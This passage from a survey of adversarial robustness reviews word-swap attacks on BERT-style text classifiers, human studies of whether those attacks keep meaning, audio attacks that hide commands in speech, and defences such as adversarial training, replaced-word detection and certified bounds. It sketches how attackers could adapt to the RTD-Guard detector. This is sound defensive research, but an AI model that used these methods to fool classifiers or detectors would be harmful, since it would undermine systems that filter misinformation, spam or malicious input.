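Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set TextFooler's limits. They set a minimum word similarity of 0.9 based on workers' judgments of word pairs. With that limit in place, workers judged whole texts at several levels of sentence similarity, and on average they agreed that the text kept its meaning at 0.98. The stricter attack also rejected any swap that introduced a new error detected by LanguageTool. The table shows the results against BERT. MultiNLI is a task like SNLI with more varied sentences.

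| Texts | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

The limit on word similarity lowered the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the rate on short film reviews from 10.6% back to 52.9%. Removing the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar check raised it to only 11.6%.

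Some attacks did preserve the text's meaning. One changed "skip the film" to "skip the films" in a review that recommended buying the soundtrack instead, and BERT's classification changed from negative to positive.

However, the lower figures are not the true rate of meaning-preserving attacks. The 4.18 rating is an average, so some of the remaining texts still change the meaning. But a similarity limit of 0.9 also excludes good replacements that score lower, as Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*.

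The same experiments also correct Jin and colleagues' comparison between greedy and genetic search, in which TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's limits and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

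Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, not the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they made it compare every version with the original and kept the same minimum similarity, its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences lowered the success rate to 7.5% on AG News and 11.1% on Yelp.

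### Estimating whole texts from single words

Hauser and colleagues also estimated that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They based this estimate on ratings of individual word swaps rather than whole texts. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, each with only the few words around it, and asked whether the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 out of 7 ("somewhat agree").

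| Attack | Average rating (1 to 7) | Share rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

They then counted a whole text as valid only if every swap in it was valid:

P(valid text) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of swaps that are valid. With q = 0.24, a text has a 24% chance of being valid after one swap, 5.8% after two and 1.4% after three. Most attacks change several words. In a larger set of TextFooler's texts, only 11% of the AG News texts and 26% of the Yelp texts differed from the original by one or two words. The sum is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

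Multiplying q by itself assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues expect this to make the estimate too generous, partly because readers are less likely to accept a text with several changes. But good swaps may also cluster in the same texts, because some sentences are easier to reword than others. If every text had two swaps, both valid in 24% of texts and both invalid in the rest, the formula would put the share of fully valid texts at 5.8% instead of 24%. The 96% figure is therefore much less certain than the ratings of single swaps, which are low enough to be a serious problem on their own.

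### How few replacements are synonyms

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, looked for the cause in the lists of replacement words. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet and ignores word senses. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense, and "urge" and "advocate" under a different one. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news texts. About 20% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

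Other attacks choose from even worse lists of replacement words. When the adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses supplied 30 candidates for a word, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. When the candidates were BERT's guesses for a blank, the average was 0.08. Over 90% of the candidates had no listed relation to the original word.

These counts probably underestimate how many candidates preserve meaning. WordNet's groups are narrow, software decided which sense each sentence used, and nobody checked whether any unlisted candidates would also fit. The counts also cover candidates before any filtering. Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted 24% of the swaps that TextFooler made, a far larger share than 0.22 in 30 (about 0.7%).

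However, the filters are still weak. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with their opposites lowered the sentence-similarity score about as little as replacing them with synonyms. Replacing up to ten words with random common ones still left the score at roughly 0.8 or higher, and attacks often set the passing score at 0.85 or lower. Checking word similarity does rule out opposites, but it barely separates synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence from synonyms of its other senses.

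A strict limit on how much a substitute may differ from the original word also favours other forms of the same word, such as "compares" for "compare", and LanguageTool misses many of the resulting errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into each of about 1,000 correct news texts, LanguageTool reported about one error per text. Some of the attacks that survived Morris and colleagues' stricter settings are therefore probably ungrammatical.

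### The largest reader study

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy ran all these tests on the same attacks. They had 378 people judge over 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine word-swapping attacks, and all of them had fooled a sentiment classifier. The table shows five of the attacks, including a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack.

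| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of being altered | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that people gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. But people also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. People did little better than guessing between positive and negative on texts altered by BAE and another attack, CLARE, but for TextFooler and three others, the difference from the originals was not statistically significant.

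Making the changes go unnoticed was much harder. Texts altered by every attack raised more suspicion than the originals, and readers who knew how many words had changed could identify 52% of them. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts they found unclear but only 26% of those they found very clear.

The study sampled texts evenly across levels of change, up to 40% of the words, rather than in the proportions the attacks normally produce. Readers were more suspicious of texts with more changes, so the 60% figure would shift with a different mix. The mix would matter less for the label results, which did not depend on the number of changed words.

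### If only the message has to survive

Someone trying to get a text past an automatic filter may not care whether it reads well. Morris and colleagues give the example of a pirated document. The people who download it know it's been altered and don't mind as long as the content is intact. Dyrmishi and colleagues also accept that the right tests depend on what the attacker wants.

Suspicion and bad grammar hardly matter to an attacker like this, but they matter a great deal to someone who writes phishing e-mails or fake news, because those texts have to convince a reader. In one altered news story that Dyrmishi and colleagues discuss, the attack introduced the name "Donald Hobo", which few readers would take for real reporting.

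The same argument weakens the findings of Hauser and colleagues and of Chiang and Lee, at least for reviews. "I highly urge it" contains a wrong synonym but still reads as praise. TextFooler's texts scored only 2.47 out of 4 for keeping their meaning, yet readers labelled them almost as accurately as the originals. So if the attacker only needs to convey "this film is bad", most of TextFooler's successes count. The drop to between 5% and 15% under Morris and colleagues' settings applies to an attacker who needs to keep the whole meaning.

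The argument doesn't hold for attacks such as BAE, because readers often can no longer tell from the altered reviews whether the reviewer liked the film. A classifier that changes its answer on such a review may not have made a mistake. The argument also fails when the message is a precise claim, because one wrong word can change the claim.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Altering a text to fool a misinformation classifier can distort its precise claims. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe a competition in which teams attacked classifiers that judge credibility. In the *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, 318 of 680 altered texts (47%) kept their meaning, 246 changed it and 116 made no sense, by majority vote among three annotators.

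BeamAttack had the lowest score in that evaluation, keeping the meaning in only 7% of its texts. Fazla and colleagues report that 63% of the texts changed their meaning and 30% were nonsense. All the texts came from the fact-checking task, and nearly all targeted RoBERTa. On the same task and model, BeamAttack scored 0.84 out of 1 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. This was the highest score among the four attacks that Fazla and colleagues compared. They attribute the changed meanings to replacements that fit the sentence but not the meaning of the original word, and they suspect that deleted words caused much of the nonsense.

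The studies of label-only attacks are more encouraging for long texts. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers to label reviews altered by their own LBA attack and by four earlier ones, with 50 reviews per attack and dataset. The volunteers gave the original label to 63% to 70% of the short film reviews. For long ones, the figure was 87% to 91% for four of the attacks and 64% for the fifth. The study had no comparison with unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many errors the attacks caused.

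They also had GPT-4o label altered texts and rate how well it understood them. It gave the original label to 87% of LBA's news texts, close to its 89% accuracy on unaltered ones, but rated only 16% of the altered texts as fully understood. For long film reviews, that figure was 68%. They don't report how often it fully understood the originals.

Whether a model can replace human readers depends partly on how well people agree with each other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with two people on 150 examples, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On whether two texts meant the same, kappa was 0.68 between Gemini and one person, 0.64 between Gemini and the other, and 0.63 between the two people. The examples came from attacks on language models that answer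 questions, so Gemini may do worse on the damaged texts that some word-swapping attacks produce.

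## Defences and guarantees against rotations, audio changes and word swaps

A defender can train a model on attacked inputs, filter or reject suspicious inputs, or try to prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer. Defences without a proof need testing against an attacker who knows about them. Blurring warped images, for example, stopped helping once Xiao and colleagues computed gradients through the blur.

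### Training on rotated images and voting

The simplest defence against rotation is to rotate and shift every training image at random. But most random transformations are harmless, and an attacker looks for the worst one. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also tried drawing ten random transformations of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss, which makes training about six times slower. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the grid of 775 rotations and shifts.

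| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations | 90.0% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 52.8% |

On ImageNet, training on random transformations hardly improved robustness and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten percentage points, while training on the worst of ten didn't lower it at all. The test is fairly demanding because the grid includes far more transformations than a training step uses for each image. It also uses no gradients, so a network can't pass just by having gradients that mislead the attacker.

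These networks had trained with black filling in the uncovered corners, which left them weaker against mirrored filling. Alternating between the two fillings during training mostly fixed this. A CIFAR-10 network trained that way had 57.0% accuracy under a grid attack with black filling and 52.6% with mirrored filling.

A second defence, voting, leaves the network unchanged. The defender makes several copies of the image, rotates each at random by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of the image size, then returns the label the network gives most often. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy against the grid attack only from 2.8% to 7.9% and cut ordinary accuracy to 80.4%. On MNIST, it made the standard network easier to attack. One likely reason is that the random rotation can add to the attacker's, so the network may have to classify images tilted by 45°.

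Voting works better with a network trained on rotations. The best CIFAR-10 result under the grid, 81.5%, came from voting with a network trained on the worst of ten rotations of up to 40°. Training with rotations of up to 30° gave 77.3%. The best ImageNet result was 56.5%.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, report much better results from voting alone. Voting over up to 1,000 random rotations raised ordinary networks' accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 26% to 85%. But they chose each harmful angle by attacking the network without the vote, so the result shows only that an angle that fools the network seldom fools the vote. An attacker who searched for angles that fool the vote might do better. Their attack was also weaker than the grid, since it tried 100 random rotations and no shifts.

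*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains a network to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. In one of its examples, an ordinary network labels a rotated milk can as a cocktail shaker, while the retrained network labels it correctly. This illustrates the aim, but searching for the rotation most likely to cause an error would be a stricter test.

### Training on warps and altered text

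Training protects mainly against the kinds of change it includes. Zhang and Wang found that warps and pixel noise together fooled their noise-trained network far more often than either did alone, so they applied both attacks to each training image, alternating gradient steps between the flow field and the pixel values. They reported that this made networks more robust overall. But the warps shifted parts of the image by only a fraction of a pixel, so there is little reason to expect the same training to protect against a 30° rotation.

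A defender of a text model can train it either on real altered texts, which take a search to find, or on noisy vectors, which take one gradient step. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried both on their news classifier and then attacked it with HotFlip. Training on HotFlip's examples cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%. Adding noise to the character vectors cut it only to 87.4%, perhaps because the noisy vectors don't correspond to any real character.

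Training with noise has also had limited success with BERT. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) compares defences against TextFooler on long film reviews. An undefended BERT classifier had 10.3% accuracy under attack. Training with PGD noise on the word embeddings raised this to 26.0%, and FreeLB++, a stronger method of the same kind, raised it to 45.3%, still less than half. Neither method reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews, which was at least 92% for all three classifiers.

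### Removing sounds that people can't hear

In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) assumed that attackers would always find some way to fool a speech recogniser. Their defence, Dompteur, is meant to make attacks audible. It removes all sound below the masking threshold or outside the range of 200 to 7,000 hertz, and retrains the recogniser Kaldi on the filtered speech.

The defender can also add a safety margin to the threshold. Suppose the threshold at some frequency is 45 dB and the recording contains a 52 dB sound there. The filter would normally keep the sound, but a 12 dB margin raises the cut-off to 57 dB, so the filter deletes it even though people might have heard it.

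The older masked attack on Kaldi never worked against Dompteur. Eisenhofer and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and let the gradients pass through it. The attacker tried to make the system transcribe 50 recordings as "send secret financial report". In the table, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is an average over short segments of the successful examples, and a negative value means the perturbation has more energy than the speech.

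| Recogniser and attack | Successes out of 50 | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, masked attack | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, no margin | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, 6 dB margin | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, 12 dB margin | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, 14 dB margin | 0 | – |

With no margin, the filter stopped every attack by an attacker who didn't know about it, but none by an attacker who did. The informed attacker only had to make the perturbation about 5 dB louder than in the masked attack on Kaldi. With a 6 dB margin, the informed attack still usually worked, but the perturbation had about three times as much energy as the speech. Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise a 24.33 dB increase in noise, which is the difference between the average for the masked attack on Kaldi and the average for the attack on Dompteur with a 12 dB margin. The Dompteur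 average comes from only two successful examples.

The filter lowers accuracy on ordinary speech. Kaldi's word error rate was 5.9%, compared with 6.1% for Dompteur without a margin and 7.8% with the 14 dB margin. All 50 attacks failed at 14 dB, but this doesn't prove that the defence always works, and Eisenhofer and colleagues expect that attacks using other recordings or target sentences might still succeed.

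The results on music were similar. The informed attack succeeded on all 50 clips with no margin, on 45 with a 6 dB margin and on 3 with a 12 dB margin.

In a listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of examples made for Dompteur clearly lower than that of examples made for Kaldi. However, someone who hears a burst of static may not realise that a device has just received an instruction. The attacker also supplied audio files directly, so the test provides little evidence about attacks through a loudspeaker, which are harder even without a defence.

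### Detecting replaced words

Word-swapping attacks often choose odd replacements, and *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect them. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has swapped into a text. ELECTRA scores every token for how likely it is to be a replacement, and RTD-Guard masks the five highest-scoring tokens. It then runs the classifier on the original and masked texts, and flags an attack if the classifier's confidence in its answer for the original changes by more than about 0.3.

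In one example, an attacker changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news story about an e-mail scam. BERT had labelled the original story science and technology, but it labelled the altered version world news with 54% confidence. After RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, BERT was 96% confident in science and technology. Its confidence in world news had therefore fallen by at least 50 percentage points, enough for RTD-Guard to flag the story as an attack.

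Other detectors mask the words that matter most to the classifier, as measured by the gradient. In an altered text these are often the replacements, but in an ordinary review they are words such as "superb", and masking them also changes the classifier's answer. RTD-Guard masks the words that look least natural. In an ordinary text these tend to be names and rare terms, which usually matter less to the label, so RTD-Guard can mask several words without raising many false alarms.

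Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on BERT classifiers for news, film reviews and business reviews. They generated adversarial examples with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues. At a threshold that flagged 10% of unaltered texts, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of the adversarial examples. It took 35 seconds to process 2,444 texts, compared with 384 seconds for a detector that deletes one word at a time.

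A false-alarm rate of 10% is high for a service that receives few attacks. If one text in 1,000 is adversarial, the detector would flag about 100 normal texts for each attack it catches.

None of the four attacks took the detector into account. ELECTRA is public, so an attacker could run it on every candidate and reject replacements it flags, much as TextFooler already rejects replacements that make the sentence too different from the original. This would leave fewer words to choose from and probably lower the success rate, but these tests don't measure by how much. The detection rates apply to attackers who use existing tools unchanged.

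### Proving that a rotation can't change the label

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated range alters the classifier's answer. Fischer and colleagues obtain one for rotation by randomised smoothing. The classifier rotates the image by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label.

Suppose an attacker has already rotated the image by an angle γ. If two rotations in a row are the same as one rotation by the sum of the angles, the classifier now sees total angles from the same bell curve, moved sideways by γ. The old and new curves overlap, so a label that won by a wide margin can't lose all its votes at once. The answer stays the same for every γ up to

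r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the winning label's share of the votes and p_B is the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 30° and shares of 90% and 10%, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so r is about 38°. If an attacker rotates the image by 30°, or one standard deviation, the winner's share falls to 61% at worst, because Φ(1.28 − 1) = 0.61. The classifier estimates the shares from a sample, so it uses cautious limits, a lower one for p_A and an upper one for p_B. The certificates of Fischer and colleagues hold with 99% confidence.

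Interpolation breaks this proof because two rotations in a row are not quite the same as one. Every rotation computes new pixels as weighted averages of old ones, so a picture rotated by 20° and then back by 20° is blurrier than the original.

Fischer and colleagues handle interpolation error with a second vote inside the first. They estimate a limit E on the L2 distance between an image rotated twice and the same image rotated once by the combined angle. For each randomly rotated copy, the classifier votes over thousands of versions with random pixel noise. Ordinary randomised smoothing guarantees that this inner vote gives the same answer for any pixel change smaller than E, which includes the interpolation error. On CIFAR-10, using 200 rotated copies with 15,000 noisy versions each required 3 million runs of the network and took almost six minutes per image.

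Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate for the stated range. The table also gives the accuracy of the underlying network without voting. Restricted ImageNet is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Images | Network alone | Certified up to 10° | Certified up to 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 88% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56% | 30% | 25% |
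| Restricted ImageNet | 78% | 62% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 38% | 12% | 6% |

On their own, the networks are less accurate than usual because they had to learn to tolerate heavy noise. The certificates are also limited because Fischer and colleagues estimated E from sample images and expect it to hold for only about 99% of images. On the two ImageNet datasets, they used ten random angles per sample because checking every angle would have taken too long, so those certificates formally cover only attackers who pick their rotations at random.

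A user also can't rely on a certificate for a test image to check whether a newly received picture has kept its original label, because the user doesn't have the original. Fischer and colleagues address this by calculating the range of values each pixel could have had before an unknown rotation. They tested this on MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, and could certify for 81% of the attacked images that the label was the same as for the unseen original.

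### Bounding every pixel over a range of angles

Other methods give certificates without sampling. They calculate the lowest and highest values each pixel can take over a range of angles and pass these limits through the network. For example, the toy classifier from the first section labels a three-pixel image "cat" if 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ is positive. If a rotation of up to 1° can change each pixel of the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) by at most 0.05, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The label is therefore "cat" at every angle in that range.

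If each pixel could change by 0.2, the lowest score would be −0.3 and the proof would fail. The image might still be safe, because a single angle determines all three pixels and there may be no angle that gives all three their worst values. More precise methods reduce this problem by splitting the range of angles into small pieces and describing each pixel's limits as straight lines that depend on the angle.

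According to Fischer and colleagues, Balunović and colleagues used such bounds in 2019 to certify 87.0% of MNIST images for rotations up to 30°, or 97% with more computation. On CIFAR-10, they certified 62.5% of images for rotations up to 10°, about twice as many as smoothing did. But unlike smoothing, their method doesn't scale to large ImageNet networks.

Interest now comes partly from aviation. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, tighten these bounds and compute them on graphics processors. Their tool covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts.

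*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends certification to changes of camera angle. It certified 61% of the MNIST cases and 69% of the CIFAR-10 cases it tested for a camera that rolls sideways by up to 5°, but only 5% and 10% for one that tilts up or down by up to 5°. It certified none of the traffic-sign cases, but 178 of those checks ran out of time, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

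A certificate against rotations doesn't automatically cover other changes. Fischer and colleagues note that a rotation combined with a shift doesn't meet the condition their proof needs, because applying two such combinations in turn isn't the same as applying one with the angles and shifts added together. This gap matters in practice because the grid attack did far more damage with rotations and shifts together than with rotations alone.

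### Certificates over lists of synonyms

For text, a certificate covers every combination of words from a fixed list of replacements. With eight alternatives for each word, a 200-word review has 9²⁰⁰, or almost 10¹⁹¹, versions. Interval bound propagation (IBP) checks them all together by drawing a box around the embeddings of each word and its alternatives, then passing the limits of all the boxes through the network, as the methods above do with pixels. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no combination can change the answer.

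The box also contains points that aren't words, which can make the result too pessimistic. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "fine" is at (1.0, 1.0), "decent" at (1.2, 1.4) and "passable" at (2.2, 0.6). Suppose a classifier calls a text positive if 3 − x₁ − x₂ is above zero. The three words score 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so all of them keep the text positive. But the box also includes (2.2, 1.4), which scores −0.6, so IBP can't certify the text.

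Bouri and Saoud instead limit how steeply the network's output can change. Each entry Mᵢⱼ of their growth bound matrix is at least as large as the slope of output i with respect to input number j, for every possible input. If δⱼ is the change in input number j, then

|change in output i| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|

In the example, both slopes have size 1. Replacing "fine" with "passable" changes the two numbers by 1.2 and −0.4, so the score can change by at most 1.6. The actual change is 0.8, so this bound is also loose. But it is quick to compute, and adding the sum of the matrix to the training loss makes the network less sensitive. Training a recurrent network this way took 25 seconds per pass through the film reviews, compared with almost five minutes for IBP.

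The method works well against existing attacks. On long film reviews, the standard recurrent network had at most 1.6% accuracy under three word-swapping attacks, and the retrained one had between 76.8% and 84.3%. Bouri and Saoud describe the 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but it is the accuracy that remained after one attack, PSO, on 1,000 reviews. A certified figure has to be a lower bound on accuracy under any allowed word swaps. Accuracy after a single attack is only an upper bound because another attack may lower it further, as PWWS did when it reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8%.

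*S-GBT*, a follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), also limits how fast the slopes change. Its guarantee is the old bound plus a positive term for this curvature. The old bound already holds without that term, because the matrix covers the slope at every possible input, so the addition can only make the guarantee looser. Any benefit has to come from the method's effect on training.

That benefit is doubtful too. Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a convolutional network that sorts questions into topics, compared with 67.3% for the 2025 method. But the new network classifies only 63.3% of unaltered questions correctly. The 90.7% is its accuracy under PSO on just those questions, so it classifies about 57% of all questions correctly under attack. The figures for the 2025 method match those in its original paper, which seems to have counted all inputs. The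 table therefore converts the new figures to shares of all inputs.

| Network and task | 2025 method under PSO | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, film reviews | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Convolutional, question topics | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Recurrent, question topics | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

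If the 2025 figures do cover all texts, the newer method did worse in all four cases.

A valid certificate covers only the replacements on the defender's list, and an attacker can use others. SAFER, a certified defence that classifies a text by a vote over copies with words randomly replaced by synonyms, had 9.5% accuracy under TextFooler in Bouri and Saoud's comparison, slightly below the 10.3% of undefended BERT. One likely reason is that TextFooler chose words outside SAFER's lists. The growth-bound methods also assume the number of words stays the same, so they don't cover attacks that insert or delete words.

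A longer list of substitutes protects against more word swaps but may include words that change the meaning. Both growth-bound papers build the list from a word's nearest neighbours in ordinary word embeddings, which can include its opposite. If "cheap" and "expensive" were on the same list, a certificate would guarantee that swapping them doesn't change the classifier's prediction, even in a review whose verdict depends on the price.
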